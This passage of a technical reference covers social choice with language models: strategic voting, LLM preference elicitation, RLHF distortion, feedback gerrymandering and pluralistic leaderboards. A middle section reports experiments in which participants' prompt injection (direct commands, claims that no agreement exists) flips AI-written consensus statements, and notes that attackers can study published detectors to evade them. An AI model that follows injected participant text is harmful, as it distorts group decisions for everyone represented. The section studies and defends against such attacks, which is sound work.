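Most votes and deliberations involve no payments, which makes honesty harder to guarantee even with a perfect model. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies to every deterministic voting rule under which at least three options can win and no voter is a dictator. Under any such rule, a voter can sometimes do better by lying. Choosing a location on a line is exempt only because that setting restricts the preferences people can have.

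Slates create a similar temptation. Suppose six people choose two statements with Fish and colleagues' Process 1, so each statement represents three people.

| Statement | Persons 1–3 | Person 4 | Persons 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a park | 5 each | 6 | 0 each |
| Build homes | 0 each | 4 | 4 each |
| Use the site well | 1 each | 1 | 1 each |

If everybody is honest, the process adds the park statement and assigns person 4 and two of persons 1–3 to it. Only persons 5 and 6 are left to support homes, so the other place on the slate goes to "use the site well". If person 4 pretends to dislike parks, the park statement still gets onto the slate, with persons 1–3 assigned to it. Person 4 can then join persons 5 and 6 to get the homes statement added too. Person 4 is now assigned to a statement they rate at 4 instead of one they rate at 6, but the slate contains both statements they like.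 The lie therefore benefits someone who cares about the whole slate.

Approximate truthfulness is still possible without money, but only if people's utilities are bounded. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) measures a lie's gain on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest gain possible under any mechanism. Without such a scale, multiplying everyone's utilities by a large number would make any small gain large.

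Rules also differ in how easy they are to manipulate. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe an experiment by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically with limited information. Borda was relatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant runoff was relatively hard. But Borda is also the most robust to random errors in predicted rankings, so a designer may have to decide whether manipulation or random error matters more. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that people who use the Habermas machine repeatedly may learn to manipulate it without understanding how it works.

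### Models that answer for bidders and students

Several recent mechanisms use a language model so that people don't have to answer long lists of questions about their preferences. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each student writes one description of the courses they want. A language model then answers about 300 questions for the student, each comparing two possible schedules. A neural network learns from these answers how much the student values different schedules, and an existing mechanism assigns the courses.

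The researchers simulated this with student descriptions written by a Llama model. The value of the students' schedules rose by 19.3 percent compared with an ordinary reporting form. An earlier method, in which students make 20 comparisons themselves, raised it by 14.2 percent.

Soumalias and colleagues prove that if the model answers more than half of the comparisons correctly, the student's true values minimize the error measure used to train the network. This result doesn't guarantee a good schedule. In simulations with random errors, a model that was right 60 percent of the time improved schedules by about 4 percent, while one that was right 55 percent of the time made them about 14 percent worse. The real models the researchers tested were right 72 to 75 percent of the time.

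The course assignment study doesn't prove that students should describe their preferences honestly. Even without a model, any course assignment mechanism that is both truthful and efficient must be a dictatorship, so the existing mechanism only approximates these properties. The study's simulations gave every course unlimited seats, so students didn't compete with one another and the results can't show whether a misleading description would benefit a student.

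*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger guarantee for an auction of bundles. Each bidder has a separate model that asks them questions and bids for them. After each round, bidders report whether they are satisfied with their bundles at the current prices, and the models of dissatisfied bidders revise their bids. The auction ends with the most valuable allocation if each bidder's payoff is value minus price and every revised bid contains new information.

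In simulations, the best language model design came close to the most valuable allocation with up to five times fewer questions than a classical method. To avoid overbidding, this design multiplies the values it infers by 0.75. However, Huang and colleagues assume that bidders answer truthfully. The auction sets each bidder's prices equal to the values in their bid, so a bidder who understates a value may pay less.

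Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, asked 781 online workers to describe the tasks they liked and to rank 50 tasks. A model turned the descriptions into numerical values. The researchers then simulated three ways of assigning tasks. One used the model's values in an artificial market, another let people choose in random order according to their own rankings, and the third let each person apply for one task.

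Two days later, 704 of the workers chose among the tasks they would have received. When many people wanted the same tasks, the workers tended to prefer the results of the first two methods to those of the single application. The study shows that people can convey useful preferences in a short text, but it rewarded them for describing those preferences accurately. In a real market, they might gain more by misrepresenting them.

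Truthfulness is easier to prove for a number than for a text. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes an auction in which several parties pay to influence a text as a model writes it. Each party submits a single bid, and its own language model proposes probabilities for the next token. Suitable payments make honest bidding optimal exactly when a higher bid always moves the combined probabilities toward the bidder's proposal, whether or not the resulting text is good.

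### Text written to influence the model

A participant can also write text that the model treats as an instruction instead of an opinion, an attack called prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested how well this works against models that write consensus statements in a doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. For 62 policy questions, Gudiño-Rosero took participants' opinions from the Habermas machine experiments in the UK, replaced one with an attack, and had seven models write a consensus statement with and without the attack. Most of the models were small, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 Nano.

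Another model classified each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. The analysis covered 35,521 pairs in which the statement written without an attack matched the majority opinion. Attacks in favor of a policy turned 79.2 percent of ambiguous statements and 58 percent of disagreeing ones into agreement. Attacks against a policy turned 49.2 percent of ambiguous statements and 35.3 percent of agreeing ones into disagreement.

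Direct commands and claims that no agreement was possible worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics. The most effective attacks therefore exploited the model's difficulty in distinguishing a participant's text from its instructions. In nearly all models, attacks favoring the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those favoring the positions of left-wing pro-independence parties.

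These rates probably overstate the effect of the attacks themselves. Groups had only about five members, and each attack replaced a real opinion. In an evenly split group, replacing one opinion with an honest one from the other side could also change the consensus. The study covers only the writing of a statement. In the full Habermas machine, participants rank four statements and can reject one that misrepresents them, unless the attack has affected all four.

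Gudiño-Rosero then added three defenses, one after another, to Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often the statement's position still changed.

| Defenses in place | Changed statements |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A reasoning model deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| Also, a short summary replaces each opinion | 41.6% |
| Also, training to count opinions before writing | 20.2% |

The reasoning model caught 99.3 percent of the attacks and deleted no honest opinions, yet the failure rate fell by only about ten percentage points, so most of the remaining failures must have had another cause. A likely cause is that the small model was bad at working out what the majority thought, which Gudiño-Rosero also observed without attacks. The last defense trained the small model to list each person's position and count them before writing. This halved the failure rate, but probably more by improving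 the counting than by resisting attacks. A model given a calculator instead of this training had a failure rate of 29.6 percent.

The complete defense changed the position of about 15 percent of statements even when there was no attack. It has not been tested against people who know how it works, and Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and write text that gets past it. The tests used only attacks that people can read, and larger models may respond differently.

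### What the worst-case theorems cover

The slate theorem by Boehmer and colleagues holds even if an attacker chooses the errors, as long as every error stays within the limits. A successful injection can cause larger errors. If it makes the model predict 7 instead of 1 for a single rating, β rises to 6 and the theorem no longer guarantees anything to anyone.

The damage an attack does depends on which texts share a prompt. If the model predicts each person's ratings in a separate call, an attacker's survey answer appears only in the calls about the attacker. With 100 people, the other 99 sets of predictions are unaffected. If all 100 answers are in one prompt, a single attack can change every prediction. An organizer who combines people in one call to save money loses the protection of separate calls.

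Writing statements is harder to protect from attack, because the model has to read several people's texts at once. PROSE limits the problem somewhat by having GPT-4o write each statement for a group of like-minded people, so an attack reaches only the prompts for groups that include the attacker. An organizer can also generate statements from several prompts that each leave out different people. The additional candidates don't weaken the slate theorem if the predicted ratings are accurate.

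Participants may also be able to attack the model through candidate statements. To predict each person's rating of a candidate, the model reads the candidate together with that person's text. If a participant can submit a candidate, or get the model to copy part of an attack into one, that text appears in the calls about everybody. Candidates therefore need at least as much checking as survey answers. An organizer could have people read them before the model rates them, which is feasible for fifty candidates but not for thousands.

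### A guarantee with some corrupted participants

If attackers can corrupt only the predictions about themselves, the slate procedure can still protect everyone else. This result is original to this reference and based on proofs by Boehmer and colleagues. Suppose the predicted ratings of *m* people can be anything, everyone else's are exact, and the generative query always returns the statement with the most real supporters. Let *t* be the number of supporters a group's preferred statement normally needs. If at least *t* + *m* people rate the same statement at θ or higher, at least one of them gets a statement that they rate at θ or higher.

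1. Suppose the procedure has not yet assigned any uncorrupted member of the group when it makes its last query at level θ for the preferred statement's length.
2. Let *r* be the number of corrupted people it has already assigned. At most *r* members of the group are then missing, so at least *t* + *m* − *r* unassigned people support the group's statement. The query returns a statement with at least as many real supporters.
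3. Only *m* − *r* corrupted people are still unassigned, so the model can overlook at most that many supporters. At least *t* supporters remain in the predictions.
4. This is enough for the procedure to add a statement and query the same length again, so the query was not the last one, which is a contradiction.
5. The procedure therefore assigns some uncorrupted member of the group at level θ or higher. The prediction for that person is exact, so they really do rate their statement at θ or higher.

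A simpler count would require 2*m* extra members, *m* to offset people who may have been assigned early and *m* to offset people the model may overlook. That is safe but more than necessary, because the same person can't be in both groups.

With 100 people and five statements of equal length, *t* is 20. Five corrupted people raise the size a group needs for protection to 25, and ten raise it to 30. With five corrupted people, a group of 24 isn't always protected. The generative query may return a different statement that also has 24 supporters, including all five corrupted people. If the model predicts that these five hate it, only 19 supporters are left and the procedure rejects the statement. This can happen at every level above the lowest, where the procedure accepts any statement.

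The argument also works if the other predictions are slightly wrong, provided the procedure makes the additional queries that the main slate theorem requires. Suppose predictions are accurate to within one point for all but five people, and generated statements fall short by at most one point (β = δ = 1). The original theorem guarantees nothing in this case, but if 25 people all rate the same statement 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, this argument guarantees that at least one of them gets a statement they rate 4 or higher.

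This helps most when there are few attackers and the model is otherwise accurate. Anyone with even one prediction outside the limit counts toward *m*, so if the model makes even one large mistake about almost everyone, *m* is close to the size of the whole population.

### Fake participants

One person can also take part under many names, and a language model can write a different, plausible survey answer for each. If these answers contain no attack on the model, it may predict the fake participants' ratings perfectly. The procedure then treats the fake participants as ordinary people and represents them fairly.

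Suppose 100 real people share five statements and somebody adds 25 fake participants who all hold the same opinion. With 125 participants, 25 are enough to claim a statement, so the fake participants get one. Groups of real people now also need 25 members instead of 20. If the fake participants also use attacks that corrupt their own predicted ratings, the result above protects only groups of 50 or more.

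In the veto procedure for common-ground statements, the 25 fakes make up 20 percent of the participants. With ε = 0, they can block any statement by claiming to prefer more than 80 percent of the model's outputs to it. They also reduce a real coalition of 30 people from 30 to 24 percent of the participants, so that coalition can block a statement only if it prefers more than 76 percent of the outputs to it, rather than more than 70 percent.

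Reserving places for statements that people wrote and voted for doesn't solve this problem, since fake participants can vote too. All these guarantees assume that each person takes part once, and the organizer must ensure this separately, for instance by inviting people from an official register.

### Biased operators and model suppliers

An organizer or model supplier can influence the outcome without taking part. Someone who controls the model controls every prediction, so *m* equals the whole population and the guarantee for slates disappears. Rules that protect people whatever the model predicts, such as the boosted veto rule, still work if participants cast real ballots and someone independent counts them, but whoever controls the model may also choose the options on the ballot.

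A model's small biases can have large effects if many people use it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a social network in which an AI system edits the messages people send one another. If its edits lean in one direction, the network can amplify the bias as people respond to each other's edited opinions. A deliberation platform that rewrites every comment for clarity could amplify bias in the same way, even if its final voting rule is fair.

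An operator can exploit even a procedure that works as designed by running it several times and publishing the most convenient result. If the strike-out procedure for common-ground statements has a failure probability of at most 5 percent in a single run, the chance of at least one failure in 20 independent runs can be as high as 64 percent, and the operator can publish the result of a failed run. To prevent this, the organizer can commit to the model version, the prompts and the source of randomness before collecting any answers, and let outsiders repeat the calculation.

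## Training AI models on aggregated preferences

The procedures so far use a finished model to help a group decide something. AI companies also do the reverse and use many people's choices to decide how a model behaves. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Sometimes another model chooses instead, often by following written principles.
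2. A reward model learns to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score, called its reward.
3. Training adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, while a limit keeps it close to the original model.

Training an AI model on aggregated preferences is a social choice procedure in which the people who compare answers are the voters and the answers are the options. The reward model handles discriminative queries, and the trained model handles generative ones. But the reward model usually predicts a single rating for everybody, so it combines people's preferences while it learns them.

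The standard training formula, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person picks answer *x* over answer *y* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))), where *r* is the reward. Training finds the rewards that best fit everyone's pooled choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) explains that if the reward model can give each answer any reward, these rewards rank the answers as the Borda voting rule does, by their Borda scores, which here are the shares of comparisons each answer wins.

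### How much a wrong reward can cost

Suppose the welfare *W* of an answer is the average rating everybody would give it, and the reward model's prediction *R* is within ε of *W* for every answer. If *x* has the highest predicted welfare and *y* is truly the best, then

*W*(*x*) ≥ *R*(*x*) − ε ≥ *R*(*y*) − ε ≥ *W*(*y*) − 2ε.

Choosing the answer with the highest prediction therefore loses at most 2ε. This bound doubles ε for the same reason that the slate theorem doubles β.

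The bound requires every prediction to be accurate, but optimization favors answers whose predicted ratings are too high. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 answers from a model deserve a 6 out of 10 and are predicted to get a 6, while the other deserves a 1 but is predicted to get a 9. The average error is only 0.008 points. The table shows what happens if a system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest predicted rating.

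| Answers generated | Chance of returning a bad one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Training has a similar effect, because it makes answers with high rewards more likely. Keeping the model close to the original gives some protection. If no answer may become more than *C* times as likely as before, the average error over the new model's answers is at most *C* times the average over the original model's. By the same argument, the loss compared with the best model that meets this condition is at most 2*C* times the original average error. For *C* = 10, this is 0.16 points in the example. Developers usually limit the KL divergence instead, which measures the average change in probabilities, so this bound doesn't apply directly to their models.

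### What is lost even with perfect learning

Even unlimited data and a perfect fit don't guarantee high welfare. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A number *s* sets how sharply people distinguish between answers. (The paper calls it β, but the slate theorems use β for rating errors.) Distortion here is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the trained model's average value.

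An example with *s* = 5 shows why some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 20 percent of people value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while 80 percent value A at 0 and each of 99 other answers at 0.1. When A is compared with another answer, the minority almost always chooses A, but the majority chooses the other answer only 62 percent of the time because its preference is weak. Each minority member's preference is ten times as strong as a majority member's but shifts the vote only about four times as much. Since the majority is four times as large, A wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. A method that gets one choice per person therefore can't identify A, although A's average value is 0.2 and every other answer's is 0.08.

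Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

*D* = (*s*/2) · (1 + e^(−*s*))/(1 − e^(−*s*)).

With more comparisons per person, the same limit holds for RLHF and for any other method that rarely picks an answer that loses to all the others.

| *s* | How often a person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee (*D*) | Proven bound for RLHF without a limit on change |
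|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in more than half of comparisons, and it does this without a reward model. The guarantee also holds when the trained model must stay close to the original model.

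That limit can make RLHF far worse. Suppose *s* = 10 and almost everybody values answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while two people in 10,000 value only B. Nearly all comparisons involving A or B are against C. Both almost always lose, but B wins slightly more often (25 times in 100,000, compared with 22 for A), so it gets the higher reward. This does no harm if the model can learn to answer C. But if the original model almost never wrote C and has to stay close to its old behavior, A and B are the only answers available, and training selects B, whose average value is 0.0002, compared with 0.1 for A.

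Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *s*. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion in their analysis. Their example relies on people comparing answers that are very different from the ones the original model writes. How large RLHF's distortion can get when the two match is an open question.

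### Adding the errors of the judge

An inaccurate judge adds a second loss to the one that is there anyway. For NLHF, the two can be separated. The following bound is original to this reference and based on the proof by Gölz and colleagues. Suppose the share of people who prefer one answer to another is estimated to within *e* for every pair, and let *U* be the average value of the trained model's answers and *U*\* that of the best permitted model. Then

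*U* ≥ *U*\*/*D* − 4*e*/*s*.

1. NLHF finds a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons with the best permitted model, according to the estimates. According to people's true preferences, it therefore wins at least a share ½ − *e*.
2. Gölz and colleagues prove that this share exceeds ½ by at most (*s*/4)(*U* − *U*\*/*D*).
3. So (*s*/4)(*U* − *U*\*/*D*) is at least −*e*, which rearranges to the bound.

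With *s* = 5 and a best achievable value of 0.8, the guarantee is 0.32 if the judge is perfect and 0.28 if its estimates may be off by five percentage points. A better judge can recover that 0.04, but the larger loss, from 0.8 to 0.32, remains because comparisons contain little information about how much people care. Collecting more comparisons reduces sampling error in *e*, but not an error that a model judge repeats for everyone.

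Human judges are also imperfect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded choices aren't preferences, since people often answer without having an opinion. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

### When everybody agrees and the reward model doesn't

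Reward learning can also violate two basic axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everybody prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rewards to follow the majority's preference on every pair of answers whenever these preferences form a ranking that the reward model can express. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that standard reward learning violates both axioms if rewards are linear, meaning each reward is a weighted sum of the answer's features.

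An example adapted from their proof has four answers with two features.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.02 | 0.01 |

Two-thirds of people give detail a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 3. The others give detail a weight of −1 and clarity a weight of 0. Everybody slightly prefers D to C, the first group because D is clearer and the second because it is less detailed. But if everyone compares every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives detail a weight of about 0.32 and clarity about 0.22. D's reward is then slightly below zero and C's is exactly zero, so the fit ranks C above D.

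The fit ranks D too low because the two groups disagree about all the other pairs, which keeps the weights small. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget that goes to common comparisons and large differences, so the tiny difference between C and D has almost no influence.

Hollender and Kraiczy also treat written principles as voters, as in training methods where a model judges answers by a list of rules. An answer that is less helpful and more toxic than another can then get a higher reward. This can still happen with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. If the differences between compared answers are equal in size and spread evenly across all directions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, even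 for answers that nobody compared, but they may still contradict the majority.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills a ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that linear rewards can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. They assume that linear rewards can also express each person's own ranking.

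### Giving each group its share of the answers

Majority consistency isn't always desirable. If 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent another, RLHF and NLHF with no limit on how much they change the model both train it to give the first answer every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes population-proportional alignment. If a share *w* of people like an answer best, the model should give it with probability at least α*w*, where α is as close to 1 as possible.

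Picking a random person and giving their favorite answer would achieve α = 1. But anonymous comparisons don't show what share of people like each answer best, because different populations can produce the same results. Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on that share, *u*, which is the answer's lowest share of wins against any other answer. The people who like it best always vote for it, so they can't make up more than *u* of the population. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to its *u*.

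Suppose 45 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C; 35 percent rank them B, A, C; and 20 percent rank them C, B, A.

| Answer | Share who like it best | Lowest share of wins (*u*) | Proportional method | RLHF and NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 45% | 37.5% | 0% |
| B | 35% | 55% | 45.8% | 100% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 16.7% | 0% |

The values of *u* add up to 1.2, so every answer gets at least 1/1.2, or 83 percent, of its proportional share. An organizer can calculate this figure from the comparisons alone. The guarantee can be much weaker with many answers, and no method based on pairwise comparisons can always guarantee an α above 2/*M* for *M* answers. With this method, lying can't raise the probability of a group's favorite answer above (1 + *w*)/2, where *w* is the group's share of the population. The limit is 60 percent for a group of 20 percent.

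Small errors in the comparisons do limited damage. If every win rate is off by at most *e*, so is every *u*. An answer that a share *w* of people like best then still gets a probability of at least (*w* − *e*) divided by the sum of the estimated *u* values. With *e* = 0.05 and a sum of 1.2, answer C gets at least 12.5 percent. This bound gives no protection to groups whose share is *e* or less.

In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method achieved an α of 0.49, compared with 0 for RLHF and NLHF. Its choices were less popular overall, beating a random film 60 percent of the time, while RLHF's did so 78 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable, because no proportional rule can always choose an option that beats every other one.

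The results were weaker when they trained a small Qwen language model. On questions about favorite colors, α was 0.09, compared with 0 for DPO. On a second dataset, where GPT-4.1 made the comparisons, α was 0.14 for different levels of expertise and 0.50 for different styles, compared with 0.13 and 0.38 for DPO.

### Choosing who judges what

Whoever collects the comparisons can influence a model without falsifying any of them. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, study a collector who decides which person judges which item. Everyone answers honestly, and the collector changes neither each person's workload nor the number of judges per item. But if Alice tends to find health answers unsafe and Bob tends to find political answers unsafe, the collector can get more "unsafe" ratings by sending health answers to Alice and political answers to Bob.

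Their first theorem shows how much the assignment of people to pairs can change the result. For three options, there is a population of 27 people in which a majority of 15 to 12 supports a given ranking on each of the three pairs. If each person judges only one pair and each pair has nine judges, the collector can choose the winner of every pair independently, and can even produce a cycle. The majority's preferred option in a pair can win 7 to 2 or lose 3 to 6, depending on whom the collector assigns to it. The theorem extends to any number of options, with a larger population, and to any workload in which each person judges fewer than all the pairs.

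The collector has introduced a large error, *e* in the NLHF bound above, even though the answers were honest. True support is 56 percent, but measured support is 33 percent, a difference of 22 percentage points.

The theorem shows only that suitable assignments exist, so it doesn't require the collector to predict people's answers. Liu and colleagues tested a more realistic collector, which used people's past judgments to predict their answers. They then trained models on the real answers of the people selected. In tests on the safety of chatbot conversations, the collector tried to make a small Qwen model flag more answers as unsafe. The share of flagged answers was 63 percentage points higher than with neutral assignments in one design and 5 to 9 points higher in three others, though one of those three increases was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

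A second test used 48 people's ratings of hazards in traffic videos. The collector could raise the trained model's average rating by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale or lower it by 3.5. The gap of about 7 points between these two results disappeared when the researchers shuffled which past videos each person had rated unusually high or low. The collector therefore needed to know which kinds of content a person judged differently from others. Knowing that someone was generally strict did not help, because each person's workload was fixed.

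Fixing half of the assignments by a public rule that ignores past judgments reduced the gap from 7.0 to 2.8 points without reducing the amount of feedback. Requiring each person to judge a set number of items from each group of similar content also helped with the videos, but not clearly with the chatbot conversations. An audit of participation numbers alone would not have revealed the manipulation, so an organizer also has to publish how people were matched with items.

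### Training that rewards honest feedback

Annotators can also try to steer a model by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators, one who values only detail and one who values only humor. Answer X has 0.5 units of each, and answer Y has 0.75 units of detail and no humor. A system that maximizes total welfare picks X, which is worth 1 in total and 0.5 to the first annotator. If that annotator pretends to dislike humor as much as they like detail, X appears to be worth only 0.5 in total. The system then picks Y, which is worth 0.75 to them.

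Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* annotators, any training method that prevents all such lies achieves at most 1/*k* of the highest possible welfare in the worst case. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule. By a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options, and both can produce very low welfare.

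They also propose an approximately truthful method. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature, takes the median across annotators, and trains the model for the worst case within the margin of error. Exaggerating a preference usually doesn't move the median. The most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per annotator, and welfare approaches the optimum as both annotators and comparisons increase. But the method assumes that people's values are linear in known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. Each annotator's comparisons must also cover everything the trained model might do, including behavior it would learn only if an annotator lied.

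Another option is to count votes for each prompt and ignore how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this is truthful. One such method picks a random person for each prompt and gives the answer they prefer. Under certain conditions, a single trained model that randomizes its answers can give each person the same average welfare as this lottery does.

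Wojtowicz and colleagues find that RLHF itself can work this way if annotators answer consistently and the training prompts resemble those the model later receives. This is consistent with the example of X and Y, where exaggeration helps because the system always gives the answer with the highest total. In their result, the model instead gives each answer about as often as annotators choose it, and the first annotator gains nothing by exaggerating a preference for Y. Stronger optimization of the reward removes this protection.

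The lottery has no worst-case guarantee for total welfare. If most people slightly prefer one answer and a few strongly prefer the other, it usually picks the majority's answer. The welfare loss was limited in four real datasets, including one of 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers. But in that dataset, the lottery, RLHF and welfare maximization all left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a designer can instead maximize welfare subject to a minimum for each person. This lowers average welfare and requires knowing each person's preferences, and the proof of truthfulness no longer holds.

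### Leaderboards that represent different users

Leaderboards also use people's comparisons to rank finished models. On the website LMArena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can hide the preferences of a large group. Suppose 60 percent of users rank six models in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and 40 percent rank them in reverse. The leaderboard's top three are A, B and C, which the 40 percent rank as their bottom three.

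The leaderboard can't detect this from pooled comparisons. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population with exactly the same results for every pair, in which everyone's favorite is A, B or C. Telling the two populations apart requires several comparisons from the same user.

A proposed requirement called local stability limits how many users may prefer any one lower-ranked model to all of the top *k*. For every *k*, the limit is a share 1/*k* of users. The ranking in the example violates this requirement because 40 percent of users prefer F to each of the top three models, and the limit is 33 percent. Putting F second would solve the problem.

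Their algorithm builds the ranking in stages, each time looking for models that suit users whom the earlier choices served badly. It asks each user for a number of comparisons roughly proportional to *k*. For a single list of *k* models, they prove that the share of dissatisfied users is at most slightly more than 16/*k*. The bound for a full ranking is about four times as high. With 20 models, the bound for a list still allows slightly more than 80% of users to be dissatisfied, and the bound for a ranking exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

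The algorithm did much better in a simulation based on LMArena data for 20 models, where its rankings satisfied the strict requirement for every *k*. The Bradley–Terry ranking violated it for the top four and top five when users with similar tasks had similar preferences. The simulation assumed that each user always answers consistently. The algorithm also has to choose which models each user compares, so it can't repair a leaderboard using data already collected.

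### What carries over to the trained model

Some of these guarantees, including that of the alternative rule of Ge and colleagues, cover only the ranking of answers that people have compared. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) enforces both axioms for any data by adding a small correction to each compared answer's reward. New answers have no such correction, so the trained model has to rely on the linear part of the reward alone, and the guarantee no longer holds. On data from a real deliberation, the paper's linear rewards still violated the axioms 16 percent less often than standard ones. Even if a reward model satisfies Pareto optimality everywhere, the trained model can still give an answer that everybody likes less than another, because it also has to stay close to its original behavior.

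The distortion bound for NLHF and the proportional guarantee of Kim and colleagues apply to the model's own answers, but they assume that training finds exactly the intended probabilities. Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time, so their analysis doesn't cover how well the model generalizes to new prompts. The results of Wojtowicz and colleagues assume a fixed set of features, so they hold only approximately if training changes how the model represents answers internally, as it usually does.

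These guarantees can survive imperfect training if someone measures the result. Suppose that for every set of answers to a prompt, the trained model's probability is within *t* of the intended one. Then each group's favorite answer loses at most *t* in probability, and average value on a scale from 0 to 1 also falls by at most *t*. In the example with three answers, *t* = 0.05 would leave answer C with at least 11.7 percent instead of 16.7. This check uses the trained model's actual answers, so it covers errors from later training steps as well as from the reward model. It can't show whether the intended probabilities were fair, which depends on whose comparisons the developer collected and how accurate those comparisons were.

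## Measuring the errors and checking the result with people

A theorem about bounded errors helps an organizer only if someone can measure the errors. Fish and colleagues tested both kinds of query and the finished slate in a pilot survey on abortion policy. They used GPT-4o, now an old model, so their figures don't describe current models, but their testing method is still useful.

### The abortion pilot

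In August 2024, Fish and colleagues recruited 100 US residents through the survey platform Prolific, whose genders and 2020 presidential votes reflected the population. Participants answered open questions about abortion and summarized their position in three sentences. They also rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, on a scale from 0 to 6.

Process 1 uses GPT-4o's predictions of these ratings only to rank people, so the order of the predictions matters more than their average error of 0.93 points. Fish and colleagues tested the order by comparing pairs of predictions whose true ratings differed. GPT-4o ordered 86.7 percent of these pairs correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. When both predictions were for the same statement, as they are when the process assigns people, it ordered 83.3 percent correctly.

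The process produced three statements in favor of legal abortion, one against it, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but support for its legality in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 US residents then rated these five statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written in response to a single prompt containing all the participants' answers. For each slate, Fish and colleagues assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

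| Ratings of the assigned statement | Process 1 | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 people | 28 people |
| Less than "well" (below 3) | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 people | 9 people |

For the last row, Fish and colleagues tested each slate against the five statements on the other slate. A violation of balanced justified representation would have required a group of 20.

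84 of the 100 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented. They gave these ratings themselves, and the model had never seen their answers, so the ratings are much stronger evidence than predicted ones. They are weaker evidence for the procedure itself, because the single prompt satisfied 78 people, and a difference of six could easily be chance in a sample this small. Abortion is also one of the most discussed topics in American politics, so GPT-4o may have learned the main positions in training, before it read any of the answers.

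### How well newer models predict individuals

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared models' predictions with a simple method that predicts each person will give the average of everyone else's answers to the same question. The simple method was more accurate on all four datasets. The models' predictions explained only 1.8 to 10.8 percent of the variance in how individuals differed from the average.

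People's inconsistency explains only part of this. In one dataset, the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61 percent of the variance was stable. The model explained about 5 percent. On another dataset, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1, and training a model on people's earlier answers made its predictions of individual differences worse.

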